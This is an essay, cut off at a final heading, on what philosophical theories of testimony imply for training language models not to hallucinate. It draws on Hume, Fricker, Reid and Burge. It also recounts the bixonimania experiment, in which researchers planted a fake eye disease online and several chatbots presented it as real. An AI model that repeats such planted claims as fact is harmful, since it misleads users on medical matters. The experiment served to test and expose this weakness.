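# What the epistemology of testimony implies for training models against hallucination

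## Testimony, hallucination and where a model's facts come from

The epistemology of testimony is the part of philosophy that deals with believing things because other people say them. Testimony here means any spoken or written report that someone might believe on another person's word, including evidence given in court, a train timetable and a neighbour's remark that the bakery has closed. Most of what anyone knows about history, science or even their own date of birth reached them this way.

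Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, depend on testimony even more heavily than people do. Almost everything a model can output about rivers or elections comes from what people wrote about them. Models also produce confident false statements, which engineers call hallucinations, and developers put much effort into training models not to do this. What that training should aim for depends partly on the much older question of when someone else's word is good enough.

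### Believing what others say

Two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrate the difficulty. In the first, a sports fan hears that their team won last night from a friend they know to be a highly reliable sports reporter. The fan clearly can properly believe the friend. In the second, the fan hears the same news from a stranger, whom they have no reason to doubt and no particular reason to trust. It is much less clear that the fan can properly believe the stranger.

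The friend's report provides warrant, and the stranger's perhaps does not. Warrant is whatever makes it proper to believe or assert a claim, beyond the claim being true. Someone who correctly guesses that a colleague's birthday is 4 May has a true belief but no warrant for it.

People can also lose warrant. Suppose the fan sees in the morning paper that the league postponed the game, or remembers that this friend likes to tease people about their teams. Each is a defeater, a reason to think that a report is false or its source unreliable. Defeaters can fail too. If the paper turns out to be last week's, the fan again has warrant to believe the friend.

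The last of the basic terms is provenance, the record of where a claim came from and who passed it on. A traveller asks a stranger for directions and hears that the hotel is three blocks down the road. The stranger may walk past the hotel every day, or may be a tourist repeating what another tourist said. The words are the same in both cases, so the traveller can judge how well supported they are only by knowing their provenance.

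Philosophers disagree about what a hearer needs to be justified in believing a report. Reductionists hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to trust the report, and that these reasons cannot themselves rest on testimony. Anti-reductionists hold that the hearer may believe it by default unless there is a defeater. Both camps have had to explain when a hearer may believe a stranger, and their answers bear on language models because a model's training text was written very largely by strangers.

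### How a model comes by its facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, divide a model's training into two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns the distribution of language in a large body of text. Developers usually do this by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts each next word well. If thousands of pages give Canberra as the capital of Australia, the model becomes very likely to produce "Canberra". If the only page about a minor battle gives the wrong year, the model may well pick up that error. Developers filter the text for quality beforehand, but nobody checks it claim by claim, and Kalai and colleagues note that it inevitably contains errors and half-truths.

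The second stage is post-training, in which developers refine the model, often by rewarding some answers over others. Human raters may judge the answers, or a program may compare them with an answer key, meaning the reference answers or documents used to mark a model's claims. This stage still relies on testimony, although a reward can penalise a falsehood however many web pages repeat it. A rater who marks a claim about medieval Hungary has to look it up in what other people have written, as did whoever wrote the answer key.

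A model also receives search results, uploaded files and the user's own messages at the time of use. A claim that it draws from this material is a claim from a visible source, while a claim that it makes from its weights alone is a claim from memory. A user can at least open a visible source and see who wrote it, which isn't possible for a claim from memory.

A model can answer some questions without relying on testimony. Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The question contains everything needed to find the answer, which is one, but in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", which is a failure of counting. To say who founded the company DeepSeek, the model would have to rely on other people's reports.

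A model functions as a listener when it takes in text and as a speaker when it answers. It receives and produces reports, and people act on the reports it produces. This comparison is about function, so it doesn't require the model to have beliefs. The definition of warrant covers both believing and asserting, and the part about asserting applies more easily to a model.

### Two definitions of hallucination

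Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. In their lead example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular models for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three different titles from three different universities, all wrong. The definition includes the word "plausible" because each of these answers looked like a correct one and could mislead a reader, whereas a string of gibberish would be an error that misled nobody.

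Formally, the plausible strings a model might produce are split into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. The model's error rate is the probability that a string it generates is in *E*. To study hallucination, *E* is defined as the outputs that include at least one plausible falsehood. This definition depends only on whether a statement is true, not on where it came from.

Kalai and colleagues describe a common alternative definition, in which hallucinations are outputs that are not grounded in the training data or the prompt. An output is grounded in a text if the text supports it, whether or not the text is true, so this definition doesn't depend on whether the output is true.

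The choice makes little difference to their proof, because they assume training data without errors. If every training text is true, none of them can support a false statement, so every plausible falsehood is also ungrounded. (An ungrounded statement can still be true, as DeepSeek-V3's answer would have been if it had guessed the right birthday.) The assumption is sensible in a proof that models err even under ideal conditions, since worse data should only produce more errors. But it excludes the case in which a model repeats something false that it has read.

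Engineers who sort hallucinations into types run into the same ambiguity. They often separate "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from "extrinsic" ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. Training data and reality are different standards, and they give the same result only when they agree. From here on, "hallucination" without a qualifier means a plausible falsehood.

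### The disease that did not exist

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, created a mismatch between the data and reality when she and her team invented an eye disease and put it on the web. She had been teaching medicine and psychology students how language models work, and found that few of them knew where the models' data came from. As she explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she wanted an example that would leave a trail through the whole system. She used the web because she knew that developers draw heavily on Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been copying it since 2007.

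The team named the fake disease bixonimania and claimed that blue light from screens caused it, with sore eyes and pinkish eyelids as symptoms. The name was a warning, since "mania" is a psychiatric term that no eye condition would carry. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on Chris Stokel-Walker's April 2026 report in *Nature*, the team published two posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, a site where scientists post work that has not been peer reviewed. Osmanovic Thunström listed a university on the papers because she expected universities to rank highly as sources, and a named researcher because she expected people to count for more than companies.

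The university and its city do not exist. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". The first paper, Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, appeared on 26 April. It reports 92% accuracy in detecting the disease and adds that this is impressive "as this entire paper is made up". Its conclusion mentions the disease's "fictional nature", and its acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. The second, Izgubljenovic, Skanesson and colleagues (2024), *Bixonimania*, appeared on 6 May. It describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals", funded by the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery".

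These statements are about as blatant as defeaters get, but they appear in the body of the papers, although NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition* places them at the start. The first paper makes its admission in the results section, and the second mentions its made-up individuals under study design. Both abstracts read like ordinary medical abstracts to anyone without some background. A physicist might notice that the "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, and a dermatologist might notice that skin types "Q and Z" are not on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I to VI. A reader or search tool that stopped at the abstract would have missed every plain statement that the disease was fictional.

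The chatbots soon treated bixonimania as real. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described it as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT gave users an opinion on whether their symptoms matched. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, put the prevalence at one in 90,000, according to NDTV. The abstract of the first preprint gives the same figure. Some of these answers followed direct questions about bixonimania, which can lead a model to treat the condition as real. Others followed questions about eyelid colour and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. The published answers are individual examples, so they show that this can happen but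 are weak evidence of how often it does.

They also don't show whether the claim reached the models through training data or live search. Osmanovic Thunström talks mainly about training data, but the dates suggest live search for at least the earliest answers. Developers usually finish collecting pretraining text months before they release a model, and the first preprint was less than five days old when April ended. Any April answers from before the preprint can only have drawn on the blog posts. So Copilot and Gemini were probably answering from a web page in their input, not from memory. Later models may well have learned the claim in pretraining too.

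People also fell for it. In November 2024 Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, three dermatologists at a medical institute in Mullana, India, published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. They studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, a condition they call periorbital melanosis, or POM. Patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, against 3.1 hours for those with mild ones, so a disease linked to blue light suited their argument. They wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure", and cited one of the fake preprints. It is hard to believe that they had read it. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made models more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it by name. That is plausible, though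 nobody seems to have tested it. The journal's claim still came from a preprint by one small team in Gothenburg.

The editor-in-chief of *Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026. The notice, listed under Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2026), *Retraction*, mentions three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease", and a loss of confidence in the "accuracy or provenance of the work". The three dermatologists disagree with the decision. The preprint server replaced the second paper with a notice on 10 April, days after the *Nature* report and nearly two years after the paper went up. That notice, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), *Withdrawn*, cites "fabricated and non-authentic content".

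By then the chatbots' answers had begun to change. NDTV dates the change to Osmanovic Thunström's own posts about the experiment, and the only company explanation it quotes is a Google spokesperson's remark that the earlier results came from a previous model. It is unclear whether the cause was new training, different search results or a manual fix. Whatever the cause, the corrected answers also rest on testimony, since a model that now describes bixonimania as a hoax is relying on better reports rather than on its own examination of patients.

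The two definitions seem to disagree about the original answers. The answers were false and plausible, so they were hallucinations by the first definition. But the models didn't make up the disease, as DeepSeek-V3 made up a birthday. The disease and its prevalence figure came from a source, and by the rival definition an answer with that kind of support doesn't seem to be a hallucination. Even this is uncertain, because the source that gave the figure of one in 90,000 also stated, some pages later, that the whole paper was invented, and it isn't obvious that a text supports a claim it later contradicts. Banchhor and her colleagues repeated the same falsehood, relying on the same kind of source, and the usual complaint about them is that they failed to check a reference.

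## The reductionist view, that trust needs independent reasons

Readers who blame Banchhor and her colleagues for not checking their reference take a broadly reductionist view. They assume that a reader needs some reason of their own to trust a paper, beyond its having authors, an abstract and a university address.

The classic statement of the view is in *Of Miracles*, a 1748 essay by the Scottish philosopher David Hume about whether to believe reports of miracles. Hume thought that people learn only from experience which things go together, and he saw no reason to make an exception for testimony. In his view, we trust witnesses because we have found that their reports usually match the facts. If experience had shown that people have poor memories and feel no shame when caught lying, we would not trust them at all.

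It follows that some reports deserve more trust than others. Hume is wary when witnesses are few, contradict each other, have something to gain, or either hesitate or insist too strongly. He is also wary of certain subjects, such as marriage. He complains that in country towns, two young people of equal rank need only see each other twice before the whole neighbourhood says they will marry, so sensible people wait for better evidence.

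### Reliable in general, or reliable on this matter

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modern reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing a report if and only if the hearer (a) has positive reasons, not ultimately based on testimony, to think the speaker's testimony reliable, and (b) has no undefeated defeater. Anti-reductionists dispute (a).

Reductionists disagree about what the reasons in (a) have to show. Suppose a friend says he has got a puppy. A global reductionist wants evidence that testimony in general is reliable, from which the hearer can infer that the friend has a puppy. A local reductionist wants evidence that this friend is reliable on this sort of matter, such as earlier occasions when he said he had a new pet and it was true.

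Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, defends the local version and thinks the global one hopeless. She doesn't expect to learn much from how reliable testimony is overall, because people are right about some subjects far more often than others. A hearer needs to know only that the speaker is trustworthy about this particular statement, which requires sincerity and competence. A speaker is competent if, were they to sincerely assert this claim on this occasion, it would be true. Even a notoriously inaccurate person can meet both conditions when reporting a headache. Competence can also fail when a generally careful person speaks about something that upsets them.

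Fricker asks for reasons that are independent in a weaker sense than (a) requires. The hearer can't take this speaker's word for granted, but may draw on everything else they know, much of which they learned from other people. This makes her position much easier to defend.

### The argument from gullibility

Fricker rejects the anti-reductionist idea that a hearer may trust any speaker by default, without assessing them. She calls this "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Anyone who can speak a language knows that people lie and make honest mistakes, and that on some subjects they do so often. When a significant share of the things of one kind lack some property, it is irrational to conclude that the next one has it merely because it is of that kind. It would be irrational, for example, to assume that a wild mushroom is safe to eat because it is a mushroom. On her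 view, hearers likewise need more reason to believe an assertion than the fact that someone made it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two cases that favor the reductionist view. In one, someone reads a claim by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. In the other, devised by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, aliens drop a notebook containing a report, in what appears to be English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The reader has no particular reason to doubt the report, but also no idea whether aliens keep honest diaries or write fiction, so it would be odd to believe it.

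Fricker expects hearers to monitor the speaker, usually without thinking about it, so that they would notice any signs of lying or confusion. She doesn't expect them to vet every speaker as a security service would. If there are no such signs, they may assume the speaker is sincere. They may also assume the speaker is competent on subjects that people nearly always get right, such as their own names and the familiar objects in front of them. On other subjects, such as a new eye disease, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

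Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson have objected that if monitoring takes no special effort, Fricker's view hardly differs from an anti-reductionism that tells hearers to stay alert for defeaters. They have a point about everyday testimony, such as what someone's name is or what they ate for breakfast. The two views differ more in medicine or history, where Fricker does not presume that speakers are competent and an anti-reductionist normally would.

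### Circles, and too few checks

Global reductionism faces a problem as soon as the hearer starts to collect evidence. To find out whether Alice tells the truth, a hearer might ask Bill, and to find out whether Bill does, the hearer might ask Carly. Eventually the hearer either returns to Alice, which makes the reasoning circular, or has to keep asking new people without end.

Fricker concedes this but denies that it matters. She thinks hearers need to justify only particular reports, using what they already believe, and don't have to justify everything they ever learned from others all at once and from outside those beliefs. For example, a hearer can check whether a friend's past reports about puppies were accurate by going to see the puppies.

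Global reductionists have replies. Jonathan Adler, who wrote earlier versions of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, cites William Alston's point that perception is in the same position, since nobody can check their eyesight without looking at something. He also reports Tomoji Shogenji's suggestion that hearers should treat the reliability of testimony as a hypothesis and test it. People who believe timetables mostly catch their trains, which would be a strange coincidence if timetables were mostly wrong. Adler says that people verify a lot of everyday testimony by acting on it, and a traveller who sees the train arrive can confirm the timetable without further testimony.

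Even so, one person can check only a tiny part of what others tell them. Tony Coady raises this objection in *Testimony* (1992), and Peter Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, thinks it succeeds against Hume. Hume counted other people's observations as if they were his own. He wrote that a dead man's return to life "has never been observed, in any age or country", which he could have known only from reports. Sorting witnesses into types is also hard. To learn from experience that dermatologists are usually right about eyelids, a hearer must first know who is a dermatologist, and nobody can tell that just by looking.

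Lipton considers what he calls the telescope defence of reductionism. A hearer first checks their acquaintances in person and finds them accurate. The hearer then relies on the acquaintances' judgement about whom else to believe, then on those people's judgement, and so comes to trust more and more people. Lipton thinks this inference is precarious because it bases trust in an enormous number of strangers on a handful of personal checks.

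Lipton proposes that, instead of counting matches between reports and facts, a hearer should believe a report when its truth is part of the best explanation of why the speaker made it. Scientists often reason this way when they infer things they can't observe because these would best explain what they can observe. In a passage that opens a chapter of *Inferring and Explaining*, Gilbert Harman splits the explanation into two steps. The witness says something happened because they believe it, and they believe it because they saw it happen. The inference can be so quick that nobody notices it. Lipton accepts at once that a return ticket to Sheffield costs thirty-six pounds, but he would not have believed thirty-six pence or thirty-six thousand pounds.

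This meets the objection, but hearers judge explanations using background beliefs that mostly came from other people. Lipton accepts this and gives up what he calls premise-reduction, in which every reason has to be free of testimony. He defends only rule-reduction, in which testimony needs no special rules of inference, so he isn't a reductionist by the strict wording of (a).

### Children and strangers

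A three-year-old hasn't lived long enough to confirm that their parents are usually right, but surely learns things from them. One reply is that small children have more evidence than this suggests. Adler cites a review by Paul Harris and Kathleen Corriveau, who found that young children keep track of how reliable their informants are. Another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Fricker's later work, exempts children from the requirement but keeps it for adults. In 1994 Fricker suggested instead that people who find her theory too hard on children may really be objecting to the idea that knowledge requires justification.

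She also describes a stage of simple trust, in which a child believes whatever it hears and can't yet conceive that a speaker might be wrong. Everyone has to go through this stage to learn a language. So the beliefs that adults use to assess speakers grew out of a time when they didn't assess speakers at all. Reductionists therefore need it to be possible for later checks to make up for this uncritical start, and it isn't obvious how much checking that takes.

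A stranger who says the hotel is three blocks away is a problem for the local version of reductionism in particular, because the hearer knows nothing about this person's record. Adler replies that the hearer knows a good deal about strangers in general. Lying is usually more trouble than telling the truth, and a passer-by gains nothing from sending a tourist the wrong way. The hearer can often tell whether the speaker is local. The hearer can also judge whether the answer is plausible, since nobody in a town would believe that the nearest petrol station was three hours away. Adler adds that people overestimate how often others mislead them, because they remember the wrong directions and forget the right ones.

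The example of casually asking a stranger for directions may also have had too much influence on the debate. Axel Gelfert's *Beyond the 'null setting'* describes it as the standard example of a highly stylised kind of case. Real enquiries tend to come with more clues. But much of what a hearer knows about strangers in general came from other people, so Adler's reply fits Fricker's weaker notion of independence better than it fits (a).

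### Poor lie detectors

Monitoring speakers is worthwhile only if people are good at it. Fricker thinks they are, at least at detecting lies, because few people are expert deceivers and the rest usually give themselves away by their manner. Kourken Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) compares this claim with psychologists' findings and concludes that monitoring does no better than blind trust. Hearers who monitor don't end up with a larger share of true beliefs, and they are just as likely to believe a false report.

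Michaelian therefore accepts that hearers need reasons to trust speakers but denies that monitoring supplies them. In its strongest form, this view implies that people know very little of what they think they have learned from others. He is more moderately pessimistic, because research on how people uncover lies outside the laboratory is more encouraging.

The finding weakens a theory on which listeners judge by tone of voice much more than one on which they judge by content and motive. A person can doubt a rumour about a marriage without studying anyone's face. A dermatologist could have caught the bixonimania preprint from its skin types "Q and Z", without meeting the author. Fricker herself says that honest mistakes are hard to detect from a speaker's manner.

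### One witness in numbers

Hume weighed the reliability of a witness against the improbability of the story, but his arithmetic was crude. He subtracted the smaller number of past experiences from the larger. Alvin Goldman's model, which Adler summarises and which builds on an analysis of courtroom witnesses, uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If C is a claim and R is the event that the witness reports it, then

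P(C | R) = P(R | C) × P(C) / [P(R | C) × P(C) + P(R | not C) × P(not C)]

P(C) is the prior, the probability of the claim before anyone reported it. P(R | C) is the chance that the witness would report the claim if it were true, and P(R | not C) is the chance that they would report it if it were false.

Suppose the prior probability of the claim is 0.01, and the witness would report it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false. In 10,000 cases like this, the claim is true in 100, and the witness reports it in 90 of them. It is false in the other 9,900, and the witness reports it in 495 of those. Only 90 of the 585 reports are true, so the report raises the probability of the claim from 0.01 to about 0.15, which still leaves it probably false.

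Suppose the chance of a false report is 0.001 instead of 0.05. There are still 90 true reports, but the 9,900 cases in which the claim is false produce only about ten false ones, so the probability that a reported claim is true rises to about 0.90. The whole increase comes from the witness making fewer false reports, since their chance of reporting the claim when it is true hasn't changed.

Hume held that no testimony can establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. In terms of probability, a true report must have been more likely beforehand than a false one if the testimony is to make the claim more likely than not. The careless witness's report fails this test, because the probability of a false report was 0.0495 and that of a true one was 0.009. The careful witness's report passes, because the probability of a false report was only 0.00099.

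The same reasoning explains why a specific report can overcome a very low prior. Suppose a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery with 100,000 tickets, and gets it wrong one time in a hundred. The prior probability that ticket 47,213 won is one in 100,000. But a misprint could produce any of 99,999 wrong numbers, so the chance of the paper printing 47,213 by mistake is only about one in ten million. After the paper prints 47,213, the probability that it won is 0.99. A yes-or-no report has only one possible wrong answer, so its errors aren't spread out in this way. If the paper reported only whether Mrs Jones's ticket had won, and got that wrong one time in a hundred, a "yes" would almost certainly be a mistake.

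A specific answer is good evidence only if what the speaker says depends on the facts. DeepSeek-V3 gave specific dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, but if it was guessing, it was about as likely to say 3 July whether or not that was the right day. P(R | C) and P(R | not C) are then about equal, so the report barely changes the probability that the claim is true.

Fricker warns against counting a claim's improbability twice. The prior already covers it, so the hearer should first judge how trustworthy the speaker is, and only then weigh that against how improbable the claim is. Bayes' theorem doesn't supply the prior or the estimate of trustworthiness. A hearer with many reports can try to estimate reliability and truth together, though the calculation is longer with several witnesses, but a strict reductionist will want at least some of the numbers to come from something other than testimony.

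### A listener with nothing but text

Hume's method requires comparing reports with independently known facts. A language model that has only been pretrained has almost no such facts to use. When an atlas in its training data agrees with an encyclopaedia, the model can only compare one report with another.

There are a few exceptions, because some texts are themselves the facts in question. If an essay says that a certain sonnet has fourteen lines, and the sonnet is also in the data, a model could in principle check the claim against the poem without relying on the essayist's word. The same goes for arithmetic and spelling, although DeepSeek-V3's trouble with the letter D shows that a model can fail at these too. A telescope defence could start from such cases, but it would be hard to extend, because an author's accuracy in counting lines is poor evidence that authors are right about eye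 diseases.

Under the strict condition, then, a text-only model has no warrant for almost anything it might assert about the world. Fricker's weaker condition is easier to meet, because the training data contains a lot about which kinds of people tend to be wrong, and about what. A model could use this to assess a preprint much as a well-read editor would. It couldn't use tone of voice, but if Michaelian is right, that matters little. However, an editor can also observe the world directly, and has spent a lifetime finding out which reports turn out to be true. All of the model's background information would be testimony, so a large and consistent set of false texts could pass every test it was able to apply.

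Fricker sets aside the "barometer" approach, in which a listener looks for correlations between the sounds that creatures make and the state of the world, without treating the creatures as agents who are asserting anything. A text-only model has even less evidence than that listener, because it can't observe the world directly.

Tools could help, some much more than others. A search engine mostly brings in more testimony. It gives a model direct evidence of what a web page contains, but not evidence that the page is right. In April 2024, a search result probably led Copilot and Gemini to bixonimania.

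Running code can give a model evidence that isn't testimony. If a tutorial says that a function returns a sorted list, the model can run the function and inspect the output. It still depends on the computer working properly, much as people depend on their eyes. Developers can also run a model's programs during post-training and reward the ones that work, so that the results affect its weights. But running code can't establish who won a medieval battle, since a program that looks up the winner in a database only returns what somebody entered there.

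Sensors come closest to what Hume had in mind. A model connected to a thermometer could compare a year of weather forecasts with the readings and work out which forecaster to trust about tomorrow. The model would still depend on whoever built and labelled the thermometer, but Lipton points out that scientists rely on testimony even in their own experiments, starting with the labels on the chemicals. A standard that excluded the model's readings for this reason would also exclude most of science.

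Checks of this kind would directly cover only a small part of what people ask chatbots about, and the rest would still depend on something like the telescope defence. They would also help little with claims the model makes from memory, unless it could connect a claim with the source whose record it had checked.

A strict reductionist could still allow a text-only model to talk about texts. A model with the preprint in view could truthfully say "a 2024 preprint describes a condition called bixonimania" without trusting its authors. But there was no reason to trust them, which the model needed in order to say "Bixonimania is a relatively rare condition."

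## The anti-reductionist view, that trust is the default

Anti-reductionists think this requirement is too strict. They say a reader of the preprint could believe its claims until there was a reason to doubt them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady was using the names of both camps by 1973. Reductionists treat testimony as a kind of inference, whereas anti-reductionists compare it to perception or memory.

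The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls anti-reductionists' central claim Presumptive Right: a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if the hearer has no undefeated defeater indicating that the report is false or unlikely to be true. This claim drops condition (a) of the reductionist view and makes condition (b) sufficient. A critic can refute it with one case in which a hearer has no such defeater and still ought not to believe the speaker.

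Defeaters come in several kinds. Suppose a neighbour says the bakery has closed. The smell of fresh bread from its open door is a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the report is false. Learning that the neighbour often mixes up the bakery and the shop next door gives the hearer an undercutting defeater. The bakery may still have closed, but the neighbour's word is no longer a reason to think so. Philosophers also separate psychological defeaters, which are doubts the hearer has, from normative ones, which are doubts the hearer should have, given the evidence. Someone who smells the bread but doesn't doubt the report has a normative defeater.

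It isn't always clear which defeaters a hearer "has". Banchhor and her colleagues would have found a rebutting defeater in the preprint's results section. Under a lenient version of Presumptive Right, they would be excused for not reading that far if they read only the abstract.

### Reid's two principles

The view goes back to Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher and critic of Hume. In his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764, excerpted in *The Philosophy of Reid*), he argues that people are born with two complementary dispositions. The principle of veracity is a tendency to say what one thinks, and the principle of credulity is a tendency to believe what others say. Reid knew that people lie, but he thought lying requires a motive. He compares lying to taking medicine, which nobody does for the taste, and telling the truth to eating. He says that even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred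 times for every lie.

Reid's best argument for credulity is that children believe everything they are told until somebody deceives them, and experience then teaches them whom to doubt. If people learned from experience to believe others, infants would believe nobody and the shrewdest adults would be the most trusting. A child who waited for evidence before believing anyone could never learn anything from a teacher, including the language in which people offer evidence.

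Reid also saw that a speaker can't create this trust by promising to be honest. The hearer would already have to trust the promise and assume that the speaker was using words in their usual sense.

That people are born trusting doesn't show that they are right to trust. Reid defends trust by comparing testimony with perception. A certain sensation is a sign of a hard surface, and people who feel it believe in the surface without reasoning. Words are also signs, and hearers move from them to beliefs in much the same way. Reid says something similar about induction. Everyone expects fire to go on burning, although nobody has observed the future. Induction sometimes misleads people. A child who has learned to avoid fire, for example, also runs away from the surgeon who inoculated him. Reid thinks the child is still far better off with the disposition than without it. So anyone who relies on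 perception and induction without independent proof has to explain why only testimony should need it.

Reid himself supplies a possible explanation. People go wrong about nature only by misreading its signs, but a speaker can deceive a hearer who understands every word. *Conspiracies and Lyes* (1998), a doctoral thesis at University College London, bases a sceptical argument on this difference. Because it can be rational for speakers not to express what they believe, it can be rational for hearers to refuse testimony even when nothing has gone wrong with it. Reid thought that lies weaken the authority of testimony but are too rare to destroy it. For that to justify trust as the default, lies must be rare wherever the default is supposed to apply.

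He also makes the default rather weak. The character and number of the witnesses, and the impossibility of collusion between them, can make testimony irresistible, but he calls its native authority "very inconsiderable" by comparison.

### A language nobody could learn

Coady tries to show that testimony couldn't be mostly false. Hume proposed comparing reports with facts, which assumes that the two could fail to match. Coady therefore imagines Martians whose reports never match the facts. A visiting linguist would normally learn the Martian word for "tree" by noticing what Martians say near trees, but these Martians would say something else there. Martian children would have the same trouble learning the language. It is also hard to see why anyone would keep making reports that nobody could use. So if the linguist can recognise Martian reports at all, a good many of them must be true.

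In *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, O'Brien describes a related idea from the philosopher Donald Davidson, that to interpret other people we have to assume they act for reasons and that most of their beliefs are true. This gives Coady's view only limited support, because a person whose beliefs are mostly true can still lie about them.

Coady's argument also doesn't guarantee that testimony is reliable on subjects that are hard to observe. People can share a language and be mistaken about nearly everything in such a subject, as long as they get enough ordinary things right to give their words a meaning. Children learn "dog" and "rain" from adults who are right about dogs and rain. Medieval physicians were right about these too, but they were wrong about what caused most diseases.

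### Burge's acceptance principle

The American philosopher Tyler Burge gives the most ambitious defence, in *Content Preservation* (1993). His Acceptance Principle says that a person is entitled to accept whatever someone presents as true, if the person understands it and has no stronger reasons against it. An entitlement, in Burge's sense, is a warrant that doesn't consist in having reasons (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Tyler Burge*). A person can have one without knowing what it rests on or being able to understand it, so three-year-olds can have entitlements. Burge offers the principle as a starting point and wonders, admittedly exaggerating, whether it can ever be enough on its own for anyone over eleven.

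Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs the argument that trust is the default. An intelligible assertion is a sign of a rational source, because only a being with beliefs and intentions can produce one. A rational source is a sign of truth, because a rational being forms mostly true beliefs in normal conditions and corrects its mistakes. So, other things being equal, an intelligible assertion is a sign of truth. The argument applies to Martians as much as to people, because it appeals only to the nature of reason.

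One objection is that lying can be rational. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. Even a rational lie works against that function, and a hearer may presume that a speaker isn't lying unless there is some special reason to suspect it.

Graham finds this hard to accept. He agrees that a scientist who believed something against the evidence in order to win a prize would be irrational, but he argues that an assertion is an action, and people choose actions by weighing practical reasons. In an example he borrows from the philosopher David Owens, someone decides to take a nap instead of a walk because they want rest more than fresh air. Nothing is wrong with their reasoning, and the same may be true of someone who decides that a lie is the best option. Graham also denies that things reliably perform their functions, since hardly any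 sperm fertilise an egg. Finally, people learn much of what they report by seeing it, and Burge himself came to accept that perception isn't reliable by necessity.

Yet Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle, and he thinks speakers are mostly sincere. He doubts only that reason alone guarantees their sincerity, so the principle may hold because of contingent facts about human social life. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, reports that by 2011 Burge had dropped his claim that some beliefs based on testimony owe none of their warrant to sense experience, but had kept the principle and his argument for it.

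This kind of entitlement requires the hearer's way of forming beliefs to be reliable in normal conditions, roughly those in which people evolved and learned to understand speech, but the hearer doesn't have to be in those conditions now. Someone surrounded by skilled liars, without suspecting it, would keep the entitlement even though they would end up with mostly false beliefs. That may be the right verdict on an innocent victim, but it is little help to a developer who wants a model to give fewer false answers.

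Burge also applied his view to computers, in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their computer checked 1,834 cases, which was far too much work to do by hand. Some philosophers concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem only by experiment, as if they had read it off a scientific instrument. Burge thought the computer was more like memory in a long calculation. In his view, mathematicians may rely on either without first studying how often it fails, unless they have grounds to suspect a fault.

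Burge's view does not clearly cover a chatbot's answer, even though the answer is intelligible and looks like an assertion. Appel and Haken understood what their program did at every stage, and could in principle have done any one stage themselves. Nobody can say the same of the billions of weights from which a model produces a figure for the prevalence of a disease. In mathematics, a model can write out a formal proof, and a simple program that people understand can check every line. No such program exists for claims about the prevalence of a disease. Anyone who knows that chatbots make things up also already has an undercutting defeater for an answer that comes without support.

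### Tigers and aliens

The gullibility objection is meant to refute Presumptive Right with a single counterexample. Defenders can answer the case of the anonymous blogger fairly easily by pointing out that most adults know such blogs vary in reliability, and that this knowledge is an undercutting defeater.

Lackey's alien notebook is harder to deal with, because its reader has no such knowledge about aliens. The aliens have no track record that could count against them. If the reader has no defeater and still shouldn't believe in the tigers, Presumptive Right is false.

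Timothy Perrine has replied that the reader does have a defeater, because the notebook comes from a radically new kind of source and the reader knows in general how testimony can go wrong. But human testimony can go wrong in the same ways. If people may believe other humans because they know how humans usually behave, then that knowledge is a positive reason, which anti-reductionists say hearers don't need. Mona Simion bases default trust on social norms that give speakers a reason to be honest, and aliens aren't subject to those norms. This is a principled way to treat aliens differently, though it makes the default depend on what kind of society the speaker lives in. Burge's argument applies to any rational source, so he seems committed to giving the reader at least some entitlement to believe in the tigers.

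### Staying alert

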